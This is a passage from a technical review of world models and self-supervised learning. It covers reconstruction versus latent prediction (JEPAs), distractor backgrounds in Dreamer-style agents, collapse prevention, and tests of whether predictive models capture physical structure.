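Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduce in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, comes closer to separating learning by prediction from learning by reward. It learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from offline data, without practising in the game. Its world model got most of its knowledge from unlabelled video and needed only a small amount of data to learn what the actions do. The policy still learned by reinforcement learning inside that model.

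### Video from a child's head

Several groups have trained networks on video from cameras worn by young children at home. This video is messier than footage from game worlds, and it is a rough sample of what a human learner receives.

In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks from scratch on about 200 hours of video from one child, recorded over two years. The best networks averaged 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, and recordings from two other children gave similar results. The researchers used labels to test the networks, but not to train their representations.

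That 70% comes from networks that learn to give matching representations to different views of the same image, which isn't strictly predicting sensory input. Orhan and Lake also trained generative models, which do predict missing input. These could complete a half-hidden object with roughly the right outline, colour and texture but got finer details wrong. In related work, Orhan and colleagues trained a masked autoencoder on video clips from one child. It could learn action categories from a few labelled examples, and its representations of objects were more robust than those of models trained on still images from the same recordings.

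In the best-known result of this kind, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network to match 61 hours of one child's video with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Given a word, the network then picked the right picture out of four 61.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The words acted as loose labels for the video, so this is further from learning by sensory prediction alone.

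The BabyView project, also from 2024, collected 493 hours of footage with better cameras and from more children. Performance improved with the amount of data, but models trained on this footage still did worse than models trained on curated datasets, especially in vision. None of these networks received a reward, but the children's own interests affected where the cameras pointed. When a toddler picks up a cup and turns it round, the network gets several views of the cup because the toddler wanted to look at it.

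### Video generators on tasks nobody trained them for

Commercial video generators train on far more footage. They mostly learn to reconstruct video by removing artificial noise, with captions as extra input. In September 2025, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, a study of Google's generator Veo 3. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction but no additional training for the task.

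The team gave Veo 3 a still image and a written instruction, then checked whether the generated video contained a solution. For an image of a maze, a correct video moved a marker to the exit without crossing a wall. The study covered 62 tasks qualitatively and seven quantitatively, with 18,384 videos in total. Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges and simulate some tool use, although nobody had built it for any of these.

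Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 by 5 mazes and its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%, counting a maze as solved if any of ten attempts worked. These scores overstate what the models can do on their own, because someone who can already recognise a correct solution has to pick it out of the ten attempts, and the generator's training didn't teach it to do that.

Veo 3 failed at estimating depth and folding laundry, and it detected edges less accurately than specialised systems. On visual analogies, it could often copy a change of colour or size to a new object, but it scored below chance on reflections and rotations, which suggests a systematic error rather than just noise. Veo 3 dates from 2025, so newer generators may do better on some of these tasks. Whether such models follow physical laws has to be tested separately, because a generated video can solve a maze correctly and still show a glass falling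 incorrectly.

It's also hard to say how much of this comes from prediction alone. The captions contain human descriptions, and Google hasn't published the full training procedure, so we can't rule out later tuning on human preferences. A language model also rewrites the prompts before they reach the generator and may have solved some of the puzzles itself. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this for several tasks, including mazes, and found that Google's language model Gemini couldn't reliably solve them from the image alone.

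### What the successful cases share

In all these cases the input, or at least the recording it comes from, has a rich structure over time, and the things worth learning affect a large part of the input. If an agent in Minecraft walks ten blocks, nearly every pixel changes. A network with a poor estimate of the agent's position will predict the next image badly, and training will push it towards a better estimate. The same holds for the shape of a room or the movement of a whole body.

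A network trained on prediction error can fail to learn what a small object on a table looks like. *FOCUS*, a study of world models for robotic manipulation, reports that Dreamer often reconstructed small, low-contrast objects as vague clouds because they contributed too little to the error.

Suppose the wheeled robot's camera image contains a dropped key that covers 4 by 4 pixels, or 48 of the image's 12,288 numbers. If the network leaves the key out and gets each of those 48 numbers wrong by 0.5, the squared error is 48 × 0.25 = 12. Getting the brightness of the whole image wrong by 0.05 adds 12,288 × 0.0025, or about 31. Training would therefore reduce the error more by correcting the brightness than by adding the key, even if the robot's task were to find the key.

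## When does reconstruction learn the wrong features?

When the background moves, the network is even more likely to leave out small objects such as the dropped key, because it also has that motion to encode in every frame.

Suppose a ball covers four pixels of a 64 by 64 greyscale frame and differs from the wall behind it by 1. A decoder that leaves out the ball adds 4 × 1² = 4 to the squared error. Faint shadows also drift across the wall, and every pixel varies with a variance of 0.01. A typical deviation is 0.1, a tenth of the ball's contrast. But a decoder that leaves out the shadows and always outputs the average wall adds 4,096 pixels × 0.01, or about 41, which is about ten times the error from leaving out the ball.

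A region's contribution to the squared error is its area times its average squared error per pixel, regardless of what the region shows. The ball would have to cover 41 pixels to contribute as much error as the shadows. A network with a small code therefore lowers its loss most by encoding the shadows first, even if someone later needs the code to catch the ball.

This also depends on how many latents the background needs. If a single number, such as the position of a lamp, determines the whole shadow pattern, one latent can remove an error of 41. The ball's position takes two latents, which together remove 4. In television static, by contrast, every pixel varies independently, so a latent that stored one pixel's value would remove only 0.01, and encoding the ball would reduce the error far more. Latents tend to encode the background instead of small objects when many background pixels change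 together in only a few ways, as they do when the lighting changes or the camera moves.

### Principal components and labels

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) give the modern form of this argument in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They start with a linear encoder and decoder, for which principal component analysis gives the best code. This method finds the direction along which the images vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. A linear autoencoder with K latents keeps the first K directions.

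To compare this code with one that is good for recognising things, Balestriero and LeCun give a single encoder V two tasks:

L = ‖WVX − Y‖² + λ‖ZVX − X‖².

X contains the images and Y their labels. W predicts the labels from the latents, and Z reconstructs the images. When λ is close to 0, only the labels matter, and when λ is very large, the solution approaches principal component analysis. The tasks align perfectly if the same encoder is best for every λ, which didn't happen on any of the datasets they tried. They therefore measure partial alignment:

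alignment(k) = ‖YᵀY Pₖ‖² / ‖YᵀY P‖².

YᵀY encodes which images share a label, P contains all the principal directions, and Pₖ contains the first k. The result is the fraction of the label structure that the first k directions capture, from 0 to 1.

For images without backgrounds, alignment was high even when the code was only 20% of the size of the input. It fell when the same kind of image had to be sorted into more classes. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, alignment rose only in proportion to the size of the code, so the code had to be as large as the input to capture all the label structure.

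Balestriero and LeCun also filtered the TinyImageNet photographs and trained a classifier on what was left. With only the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, the classifier reached 45% accuracy. With only the bottom directions, which explain 20%, it reached 55%. (The two sets overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100.)

This experiment shows where the useful information is, but not what an autoencoder represents, because the classifier learned from labels. A large enough autoencoder can eventually store both sets of directions, but in the paper's experiments, nonlinear autoencoders learned the top directions first and the bottom ones much more slowly. So the reconstructed images can look convincing long before the latents are much use for recognising objects.

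A low reconstruction error doesn't show whether a network has yet learned features useful for classification. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten classes, adding a label loss to one network in each pair. For a given reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A network could therefore learn a better representation without increasing its pixel error, but the more accurate networks had help from labels, so the experiment doesn't show that reconstruction alone would ever find that representation.

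### Why does masking help when Gaussian noise doesn't?

A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct an image from a damaged copy. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in the linear case, adding Gaussian noise of equal variance to every pixel does not change how useful the learned representation is for any later task.

Suppose the noise has variance σ². Encoding a direction with variance v then removes an error of

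v² / (v + σ²).

With noise variance σ² = 1, encoding a direction with variance 41 reduces the squared reconstruction error by about 40, and encoding one with variance 4 reduces it by 3.2. Both reductions are smaller than without noise, but the larger variance always gives the larger reduction, so the code keeps the same directions as before.

Masking changes which directions reconstruction learns. If each pixel stays visible with probability p, masking multiplies each pixel's variance by p but the covariance between two pixels by p², because both have to be visible. This favours features that connect different parts of the input, as with the robot's hidden touch reading.

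Masking only helps if the mask is suitable. On a dataset of handwritten Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, masks larger than a single pixel reduced it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, masking improved alignment, especially for small codes. The best patch size also varied between datasets. Designers can find out without labels that some kinds of noise will have no effect, but they need to know something about the task to tell whether a kind that does have an effect will help.

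Masked autoencoders are the best-known success of this approach. According to Balestriero and LeCun, masking raised accuracy on ImageNet from about 50% to between 70% and 74%, and fine-tuning with labels raised it to 84%. Without fine-tuning, accuracy was still improving after 1,600 passes through the data, which fits their claim that the useful features are learned late in training.

Even with masking, the network might not learn to represent the ball. The loss still adds up squared errors over pixels, and one masked patch can hide all four pixels of the ball. If nothing else in the frame indicates where the ball is, the prediction with the lowest expected error is close to an empty wall.

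### When is reconstruction the better choice?

The main alternative to reconstruction is latent prediction, in which the network predicts a representation instead of pixels. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for linear models. In its version of latent prediction, the network has to give similar representations to two copies of an input that have been altered by random changes, called augmentations. In reconstruction, the network has to recover the original input from an augmented copy.

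The data have relevant components and irrelevant ones, such as a background. A good encoder keeps only the relevant ones. Augmentations can help by adding variation to the irrelevant components, and α is the strength of this added variation relative to the natural variation.

The conditions are easiest to read when the augmentations do nothing else. Let s be the variance of the weakest relevant component and v the variance of the strongest irrelevant one. With unlimited data,

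- reconstruction discards the irrelevant components if α² > v/s − 1;
- latent prediction discards them if α² > 0.

With s = 4 and v = 41, reconstruction needs α² > 9.25, so the artificial variation has to be more than three times as strong as the real shadows. Latent prediction works with any nonzero amount. If the shadows are much fainter, with v = 1, the condition for reconstruction becomes α² > −0.75, which always holds. Reconstruction then needs no augmentation, but latent prediction still needs some.

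The full result also allows other augmentations, which change the threshold. Reconstruction's condition is easier to meet if all the irrelevant components vary less than the threshold, and latent prediction's is easier if they all vary more. If the components fall on both sides, the result doesn't show which method is better. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction when irrelevant variation is weak and nobody knows which augmentations would help, and latent prediction when irrelevant variation is strong or good augmentations are available.

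More data can't make up for augmentations that don't meet these conditions. A network trained on labels can learn to ignore the background if the same label appears with many different backgrounds. A self-supervised network has no labels, so when irrelevant variation is strong, it depends on its designers to choose augmentations that vary the irrelevant features. Both kinds of training therefore use someone's judgment of what is irrelevant, expressed in the labels or the augmentations.

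Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on ImageNet photographs with increasing amounts of pixelation, noise and blur. Between the mildest and most severe levels, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, while the latent predictors DINO and BYOL lost 10.5% and 12.4%. These results agree with the linear theory, but the methods differ in more than their prediction target. BYOL, for instance, used a different type of network from the other two.

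### Dreamer with a video in the background

In 2026 several groups tested how distractors affect Dreamer, which relies heavily on reconstruction. In *STARWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, on six simulated control tasks with video playing behind the body the agent controls. The video frames were in order in one condition and shuffled in the other. The table gives scores out of 1,000 on four of the tasks, averaged over three runs. STARWM is the team's modified version of DreamerV3, and STARWM-R is a variant that makes additional use of reward.

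| Method and background | Walker Walk | Cheetah Run | Cartpole Swingup | Ball-in-cup Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no video | 954 | 895 | 840 | 965 |
| DreamerV3, video in order | 327 | 73 | 160 | 118 |
| DreamerV3, shuffled video | 517 | 213 | 144 | 23 |
| STARWM, video in order | 905 | 453 | 309 | 114 |
| STARWM, shuffled video | 851 | 469 | 563 | 98 |
| STARWM-R, video in order | 857 | 405 | 771 | 304 |
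| STARWM-R, shuffled video | 873 | 432 | 651 | 303 |

DreamerV3's scores collapsed even though the tasks and bodies hadn't changed. The runs with ordered video lasted three million steps and the others one million, so the two video conditions aren't directly comparable.

In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) found a similar failure in an earlier version of Dreamer on three control tasks with natural video backgrounds. A network that predicted learned features instead of pixels also did badly, so removing reconstruction isn't enough by itself. The study is small, with three runs per setting, and reports its scores only as curves.

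A policy can score poorly for reasons other than a bad representation, so Zhang and colleagues built a test called NoisyShape, which has no task and no useful reward. Each image shows a coloured shape on a random video frame. The available actions change the shape's colour, or its size and type, while its position jumps at random. After training, the team used separate networks to read these properties from the latents.

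DreamerV3's latents gave the shape's position almost exactly, although position is useless for predicting the next frame. They gave the type of shape correctly only 69% of the time, and this fell to 29% after the model had imagined 15 steps ahead, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Colour was preserved almost perfectly. This fits the pixel-area argument, because moving or recolouring a shape changes many pixels, while replacing a square with a pentagon mostly changes a few near the edge. STARWM still gave the type correctly 99.6% of the time after 15 steps, and its latents contained little information about position.

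### Repairs that use the agent's own actions

STARWM keeps reconstruction but divides the image between two codes. An attention module marks certain regions, and only features from those regions enter the world model. A second code helps reconstruct everything else, and the model discards it when simulating the future. The background still affects the reconstruction loss, but it no longer has to take up space in the code used for planning.

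Two training signals determine where the attention goes. One is inverse dynamics, which predicts the agent's action from the features before and after it. The other makes the features of consecutive frames more alike than those of randomly paired frames. Reconstruction errors can't change the attention. When Zhang and colleagues let these errors change it, performance with shuffled video collapsed.

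*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters the image before it reaches the encoder and reconstructs only the filtered version. A filter that blacked out the whole image would leave nothing difficult to reconstruct, so the network also has to predict the agent's last action from the change in its features, which it can't do from black images. Islam and Huber report that TaskSense matches DreamerV3 on ordinary control tasks and consistently beats it on versions with distractors.

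Neither system needs a person to specify the relevant objects. But inverse dynamics relies on the assumption that the things worth representing are those the agent controls. This assumption fails in Ball-in-cup Catch, where the agent moves the cup and the ball swings passively on a string. STARWM scored about 100 on this task with either kind of video, roughly a tenth of DreamerV3's score without video.

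A stationary target can also be hard to distinguish from irrelevant video. In the Reacher task, an arm must touch a target that stays put during each attempt. STARWM scored 690 when the video frames were shuffled but only 391 when they were in order. The model can learn to attend to the target because it looks the same from frame to frame and differs between attempts, but ordered video has similar properties. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can't determine from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters for the task.

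Small objects also remain a problem. STARWM's attention works on an 8 by 8 grid, so each cell covers 64 pixels of a 64 by 64 frame. The four-pixel ball would fill a sixteenth of a cell. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the grid can be too coarse for tiny objects.

### Repairs that bring in outside knowledge

STARWM-R also trains the attention to predict reward. This raised the Reacher score with ordered video from 391 to 789, and the Cartpole score from 309 to 771. Zhang and colleagues say that it fixes the failures, but a score of about 300 on Ball-in-cup Catch is a partial fix at best. Reward also now helps determine what the network represents, which prediction error was supposed to do alone. On the control tasks, even the default version trains only its attention without reward, because it keeps Dreamer's reward loss and learns its policy from reward.

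Another option is to remove the background from the loss. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, do this for models that learn from video without recorded actions. The model infers a code for what changed between two frames and uses it to predict the later frame. A small number of labelled examples then links these codes to real motor commands. If the background moves, the code tends to describe the background instead of the agent. Their masked loss is

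L = Σ Mᵢ(ôᵢ − oᵢ)² / Σ Mᵢ,

where Mᵢ is 1 for pixels that show the agent and 0 for all others. If the mask picked out the ball in the first example, leaving out the ball would give a loss of 4/4 = 1, and the shadows on the wall would add nothing.

On four control tasks with distractors, the masked loss raised the average return from 8% to 36% of an expert's. A competing method that used true action labels during its main training reached 57%. On ten robot-arm tasks, distractors reduced the unmasked method's success rate from 85% to 64% of the expert's, while the masked method stayed at 83%. The masks didn't have to be precise. Even when their outlines were off by three pixels, the inferred codes were more accurate than the unmasked method's.

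The masks come from a separate segmentation model, and somebody has to draw a box around the agent in the first frame. That takes little effort, but it means a person decides which part of the image matters, and they may choose the wrong part. A mask around a robot arm leaves out the ball the arm is supposed to catch, so errors in predicting the ball don't count toward the training loss. Fechner and colleagues leave the input unmasked, which lets the encoder use other objects if they help predict how the agent will move.

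The encoder in *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses even more outside information. It receives a written description of the task and trains on pairs of images from the same moment, one with distractors (moving objects that resemble the target) and one without. With eight distractors, the system kept an average of 83.8% of its original planning success, against 42.0% for the comparison systems. This shows that latent predictors also have trouble when nothing specifies which object matters, but it isn't evidence about reconstruction loss, because none of the comparison systems reconstructs pixels. In one environment, several T-shaped blocks slide around, and only the task description identifies the one to push. A different description would make that block a distractor, so no fixed mask could be right for both tasks.

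## Does it help to predict learned features instead of raw input?

A reconstruction loss adds up errors over pixels, which is why the shadows in the earlier example counted ten times as much as the ball. Latent prediction compares representations instead, so how much something counts no longer depends on the area it covers. Networks that learn this way are called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022.

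Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe one of the simplest. Each training step has four parts:

1. The encoder turns the current image oₜ into latents zₜ.
2. The same encoder turns the next image oₜ₊₁ into latents zₜ₊₁.
3. A predictor takes zₜ and the action aₜ and outputs a guess, ẑₜ₊₁.
4. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the second encoding, L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖².

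A JEPA has no decoder. If leaves are blowing about outside the window, a pixel predictor makes an error for every leaf it misplaces, but a JEPA's encoder can leave the leaves out of both encodings so that they add nothing to the loss. Unfortunately, the encoder can also lower the loss by leaving out everything else.

### Why doesn't the encoder output a constant?

If the encoder outputs 200 zeros for every image and the predictor always guesses 200 zeros, the loss is 0, the lowest possible value, but the latents contain no information. This failure is called collapse. In one milder version, the encoder divides every latent by 10 and the predictor adjusts, so the loss falls by a factor of 100 although the network has learned nothing.

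Dreamer also predicts latents, but it has to reconstruct the image from them, so its encoder can't produce the same latent for every image. A JEPA doesn't reconstruct its input, so it needs another way to prevent this.

One option is to apply a stop-gradient, which Dreamer also uses, to zₜ₊₁. Training then moves the guess towards the target, but not the reverse. Many systems also compute the target with a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's. A constant code would still give a loss of 0, but these methods make training less likely to reach it. Maes and colleagues note that nobody fully understands why the methods work, and that in general they don't minimise any well-defined loss.

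Contrastive losses make collapse expensive. The network receives the true future image along with many unrelated ones, and has to give the true one the highest score:

L = −ln [ exp(s_true) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ],

where sⱼ measures how well candidate j matches the prediction. A constant code gives every candidate the same score. With 64 candidates, its loss is ln 64, or about 4.16, while a code that reliably picks out the right image gets close to 0.

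LeWorldModel instead adds a loss term called SIGReg, which pushes the latents towards a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Testing this directly for 192 latents is hard, so SIGReg projects them onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from that distribution. It penalizes a constant code, which puts every image at the same point, and a code divided by 10, which has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1.

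An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, trained LeWorldModel with and without the SIGReg term on TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms. Without SIGReg, the median distance between latents fell from about 18 to 0.006, and the agent's success rate fell from 96–99% to 33%.

### Does latent prediction match reconstruction?

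LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters and learns from recorded images and actions, without reward. To test it, Maes and colleagues give a planner a picture of the goal, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted final latents are close to the picture's latents. LeWorldModel did better than two other JEPAs at pushing a block into position (Push-T) and moving a two-jointed arm (Reacher). It did slightly worse than one of them at moving a cube with a robot arm, and worse than both on TwoRoom, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect that TwoRoom has too little variety to fill a 192-dimensional normal distribution. Neither of the other JEPAs reconstructs pixels, so these comparisons don't test whether predicting latents works better than reconstruction.

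In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) make that comparison more directly. They remove the reconstruction loss from the third version of Dreamer and train it to predict the features that the encoder extracts from the next image. They use a stop-gradient and, in place of an averaged second encoder, give the predictor a higher learning rate than the encoder so that it can keep up as the features change.

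The test is Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. Its score favours breadth, so reaching a new achievement in 1% of games raises it more than improving an old one from 90% to 100%. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Method | What replaces reconstruction | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Nothing, it reconstructs pixels | 14.5 ± 1.6 |
| Dreamer-CDP | Predicting features | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
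| Dreamer-CDP, reward errors blocked | Predicting features | 12.7 ± 1.6 |
| MuDreamer | Predicting actions and value | 7.3 ± 2.6 |
| DreamerPro | Predicting which cluster an image belongs to | 4.7 ± 0.5 |
| Dreamer without reconstruction | Nothing | 3.2 ± 1.2 |

Dreamer-CDP is clearly better than the earlier methods without reconstruction, but it looks roughly equal to Dreamer. Their ranges overlap, and Hauri and Zenke took Dreamer's figure from earlier publications instead of running it themselves. Dreamer was ahead on total reward, with 11.7 against 9.8.

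In the third row, errors in predicting reward no longer shaped the representation, and the score fell by 3.5 points. The full version's score therefore depended partly on reward, not on sensory prediction alone.

### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants expect by checking whether the infants look longer at events that break physical rules. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave video predictors a similar test. It uses pairs of videos that are identical except that one shows an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. A model passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible video.

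V-JEPA learns from natural video by predicting the learned features of hidden regions. Without any additional training, it scored well above chance on tests of properties such as object permanence, while pixel predictors stayed closer to chance. This is probably the most striking result in favour of predicting features. But the test measures V-JEPA's error in features and a pixel predictor's error in pixels. A small missing ball adds little to the pixel error, so a pixel predictor could do badly even if it had learned that balls don't vanish.

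Maes and colleagues ran a related test on LeWorldModel. The prediction error rose significantly in all three environments when an object suddenly jumped to a random place, but the rise was smaller and not significant when an object suddenly changed colour. They take this as a sign that the model responds more to physical changes than to visual ones. It could also mean that the latents contain little about colour, which would be a problem for a robot that has to fetch a red cup.

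### Moving backgrounds again

Predicting learned features should help most when the background is full of irrelevant motion. The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from small studies.

Li's *Contrastive World Models*, from September 2026, replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with a contrastive one. The model learns to match its current state and the next few actions to patches of the correct future image. With plain backgrounds, this method, ordinary Dreamer and a feature predictor with a slow-moving target encoder reached similar scores. With coloured balls bouncing behind the agent, the contrastive method matched or beat Dreamer on two of three tasks, and with natural video it was far ahead on all three. The feature predictor did badly with natural video and failed on every task with the balls.

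Li suggests that the feature predictor could lower its loss by encoding the balls' motion. It's less clear why the contrastive loss avoids this, since a distinctive background should make the correct future image easier to pick out. Li's explanation is that distractors don't consistently help with every patch. The details of the contrastive method evidently matter, because an earlier contrastive version of Dreamer did worse than reconstruction on most tasks.

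In *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026), the distractors are coloured rectangles that slide along the image edges and never cover anything relevant. The table gives success rates (%) for models trained and tested with two rectangles, alongside rates for clean images.

| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | LeWorldModel, rectangles | CF-JEPA, clean | CF-JEPA, rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86 | 7 | 61 | 48 |
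| Push-T | 96 | 1 | 78 | 87 |
| Cube | 74 | 42 | 81 | 85 |
| TwoRoom | 87 | 33 | 95 | 95 |

On Reacher, adding two sliding rectangles to the scene cut the effective number of directions in which LeWorldModel's latents varied from 48 to about 2, even with SIGReg in its loss. A rectangle that slides at constant speed is easy to predict, so latents that track it can keep the prediction loss low even if they no longer encode the thin arm.

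CF-JEPA divides its 192 latents into 128 for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. Training makes the agent's action easy to infer from changes in the first group and hard to infer from changes in the second, and the planner uses only the first. This design lowers performance on clean images in Reacher and Push-T relative to LeWorldModel, but the size of the drop is uncertain because Byrd and colleagues took LeWorldModel's clean scores from its original paper. That paper reported 86% on clean Reacher images, while An and colleagues measured only 59%.

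The Cube scores also need careful interpretation, because the robot's controller moves the gripper directly to a requested position, so the planner doesn't need to know where the arm is. Byrd and colleagues found that success was unchanged when the robot was out of the camera's view.

Less visible changes can also lower performance. When An and colleagues added faint random noise to the images, LeWorldModel's success rate fell by between 22 percentage points (on Cube) and 75 (on Push-T). Training on noisy images recovered much of the loss.

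### A falling loss can hide the problem

A model can lose its usefulness for control while its predictions improve. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) trained latent predictors on a small grid and added up to 30 moving cells that the agent couldn't affect. The distance between predictions for different actions in the same state fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, so the model predicted practically the same future whatever the agent did. Its validation loss, on held-out data, kept improving.

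The latents still contained the information needed to work out an action's effect, but the predictor barely used it. In 17 of 36 runs on the Atari game Freeway, the saved model with the lowest validation loss, which is the one normally chosen, was one of these action-blind models.

The repair is to average the predictions over all possible actions and subtract that average from each prediction. If moving left gives a predicted value of 10.1 and moving right gives 9.9, the average is 10, and the differences of +0.1 and −0.1 show what each action changes. This works on models that are already trained. It fails when the distractor moves with the agent's actions, as the robot's shadow would.

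### Can a single image show speed?

A photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't reveal which way the ball is moving. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turn this into a proof about JEPAs. If an image depends only on the positions q of the objects, then the latents are

z = encoder(image(q)),

and two scenes with the same positions but opposite velocities have identical latents. No amount of training can change that. A predictor with only these latents and the action minimises its squared error by predicting the average of the possible futures. If a ball at position 5 is equally likely to move to 4 or 6, and a latent records its position, the best prediction is 5, a ball that stands still.

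They tested the released LeWorldModel networks on all four of its tasks. Linear readouts from single-image latents recovered position almost perfectly but did no better than chance on velocity. Readouts from three consecutive images did no better. The proof doesn't cover the three-image result, since three positions should reveal a velocity. The movement between frames may have been small compared with the error in each position. In a separate Push-T experiment, three frames did carry some information about velocity.

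This weakness hardly affects performance on the released tasks, because objects in Push-T stop almost as soon as the agent stops pushing. It matters more when the agent has to arrive somewhere and stay there, because a still picture of the goal looks the same whether the agent has stopped or is passing through at speed.

Adding a second code for changes between frames reduced the final distance from the goal by 55% on a pendulum task and 64% on a cart-pole task, compared with a baseline that received only one frame at a time. A predictor with a recurrent memory forecast motion at least as well in two of three environments. The problem therefore comes from encoding one image at a time, and a single-frame autoencoder has it too.

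### When does a JEPA recover the true state?

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that latent prediction with a Gaussian regulariser can recover the variables that generated the images. Their simplest world has independent variables, each with a standard normal distribution, which change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar consecutive states are. The network has to make the representations of consecutive images as similar as possible while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian.

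A latent that is a linear function of the true variables has a correlation of ρ between consecutive steps. The correlation is ρ² for a purely quadratic function and ρ³ for a purely cubic one, so with ρ = 0.9 the three correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Any nonlinear distortion makes consecutive latents less similar, so the best encoder is linear. The Gaussian constraint leaves only a rotation or reflection of the true variables.

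The theorem requires that the variables be independent, that their distribution stay the same over time, and that the noise be additive. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds meeting these conditions, only Gaussian ones guarantee a linear result. Whether a bumper is touching a wall is a binary variable, so it is not Gaussian. The theorem also assumes that each image contains the whole state, so the state cannot include velocity, and that the network has exactly as many latents as the world has variables. Part of the guarantee still holds for solutions close to the optimum, and the experiments include cases outside the assumptions, but the theorem still does not guarantee the result for a robot in a flat.

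Even the ideal result leaves the variables mixed. If the true variables are distance and brightness, a 45-degree rotation gives one latent proportional to their sum and another proportional to their difference. *DSReg* (2026) addresses this ambiguity and notes that earlier proofs about recovering individual variables relied on reconstruction, which a JEPA doesn't do.

Another theorem, from *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows that low training error limits how much worse a model's plans are than the best ones. For plans of several steps, the proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, and the bound grows with the number of steps. According to the paper, a short code may not be able to represent every relevant transition, but a long one needs more data, and predicting raw input is the extreme case of a long code.

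They judge a plan by its probability of reaching a given goal image. This doesn't extend to every goal because, as Kim (2026) explains in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, latents can be sufficient for predicting observations and still lack a distinction that affects reward.

### What latent prediction gives up

When a model reconstructs raw input, the recording fixes the target before training starts. In latent prediction, an encoder turns the recording into the target, and that encoder changes during training. The loss can therefore fall because the predictor has improved or because the target has become easier to predict. This differs from exploiting a reward because the recording is fixed, so the robot can't make the target easier by driving somewhere else. But the error no longer depends only on sensory input, and designers have to add a rule, such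 as SIGReg, that constrains the latents.

The loss also becomes a poor way to compare models, because each JEPA measures error in its own learned space, whereas autoencoders that reconstruct the same images measure it in the same units. Other internal measures can mislead too. An and colleagues trained TwoRoom models with different amounts of SIGReg, and the collapsed model was the least sensitive to image noise because nearly all its latents were the same. To detect the collapse, they also checked whether different states remained distinguishable, which required labels for the true states.

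A person can watch Dreamer's imagined future as a video, because the model includes a decoder. A JEPA has no decoder, but researchers can train one afterwards without changing the latents, and this is often informative. Maes and colleagues recovered the general layout of a scene this way, but not finer details such as the angle of the gripper. When Byrd and colleagues decoded the latents of a LeWorldModel trained with sliding rectangles, the robot arm was missing. A convincing picture is weaker evidence about the latents than a missing arm, because the decoder also learns what typical scenes look like and can fill in details that the latents lack.

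## Does accurate prediction show that a model has understood the world?

Low prediction error is weak evidence about what a model has learned, even when training has gone well. Suppose a network learns from videos of balls that roll along a table at 1 to 2 pixels per frame. If x is a ball's position and v is how far it moved in the last frame, either of these rules predicts the next position perfectly:

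x′ = x + v

x′ = x + min(v, 2)

A ball that rolls at 5 pixels per frame shows the difference between the two rules. The first still predicts its motion correctly, while the second wrongly predicts that the ball will slow to 2 pixels per frame. A network could also copy the speed of the most similar ball in its training data, which would work well only for balls like those it was trained on. More test videos won't reveal the difference if they only show familiar speeds.

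"Understanding" is a vague word, so researchers usually test something narrower. They check whether predictions stay accurate when conditions change, or whether what the model has learned helps it answer other questions about the same system.

### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained why orbits are ellipses and also applied to problems other than orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

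Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had to predict the next positions from the positions so far. On solar systems outside the training data, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

They then tested the network's inductive bias, meaning which generalisations it tends to prefer when the data allow several. The test has four steps:

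1. Choose a candidate world model. Here it is the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make 100 small datasets, each with a different simple function of that state as the correct output.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Check whether the copies give similar outputs for similar states, and compare them with an oracle that receives the true state.

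Many functions fit a small dataset, so the test only requires the network's outputs to depend on the state in roughly the way the oracle's do. The network failed the test, often giving similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states.

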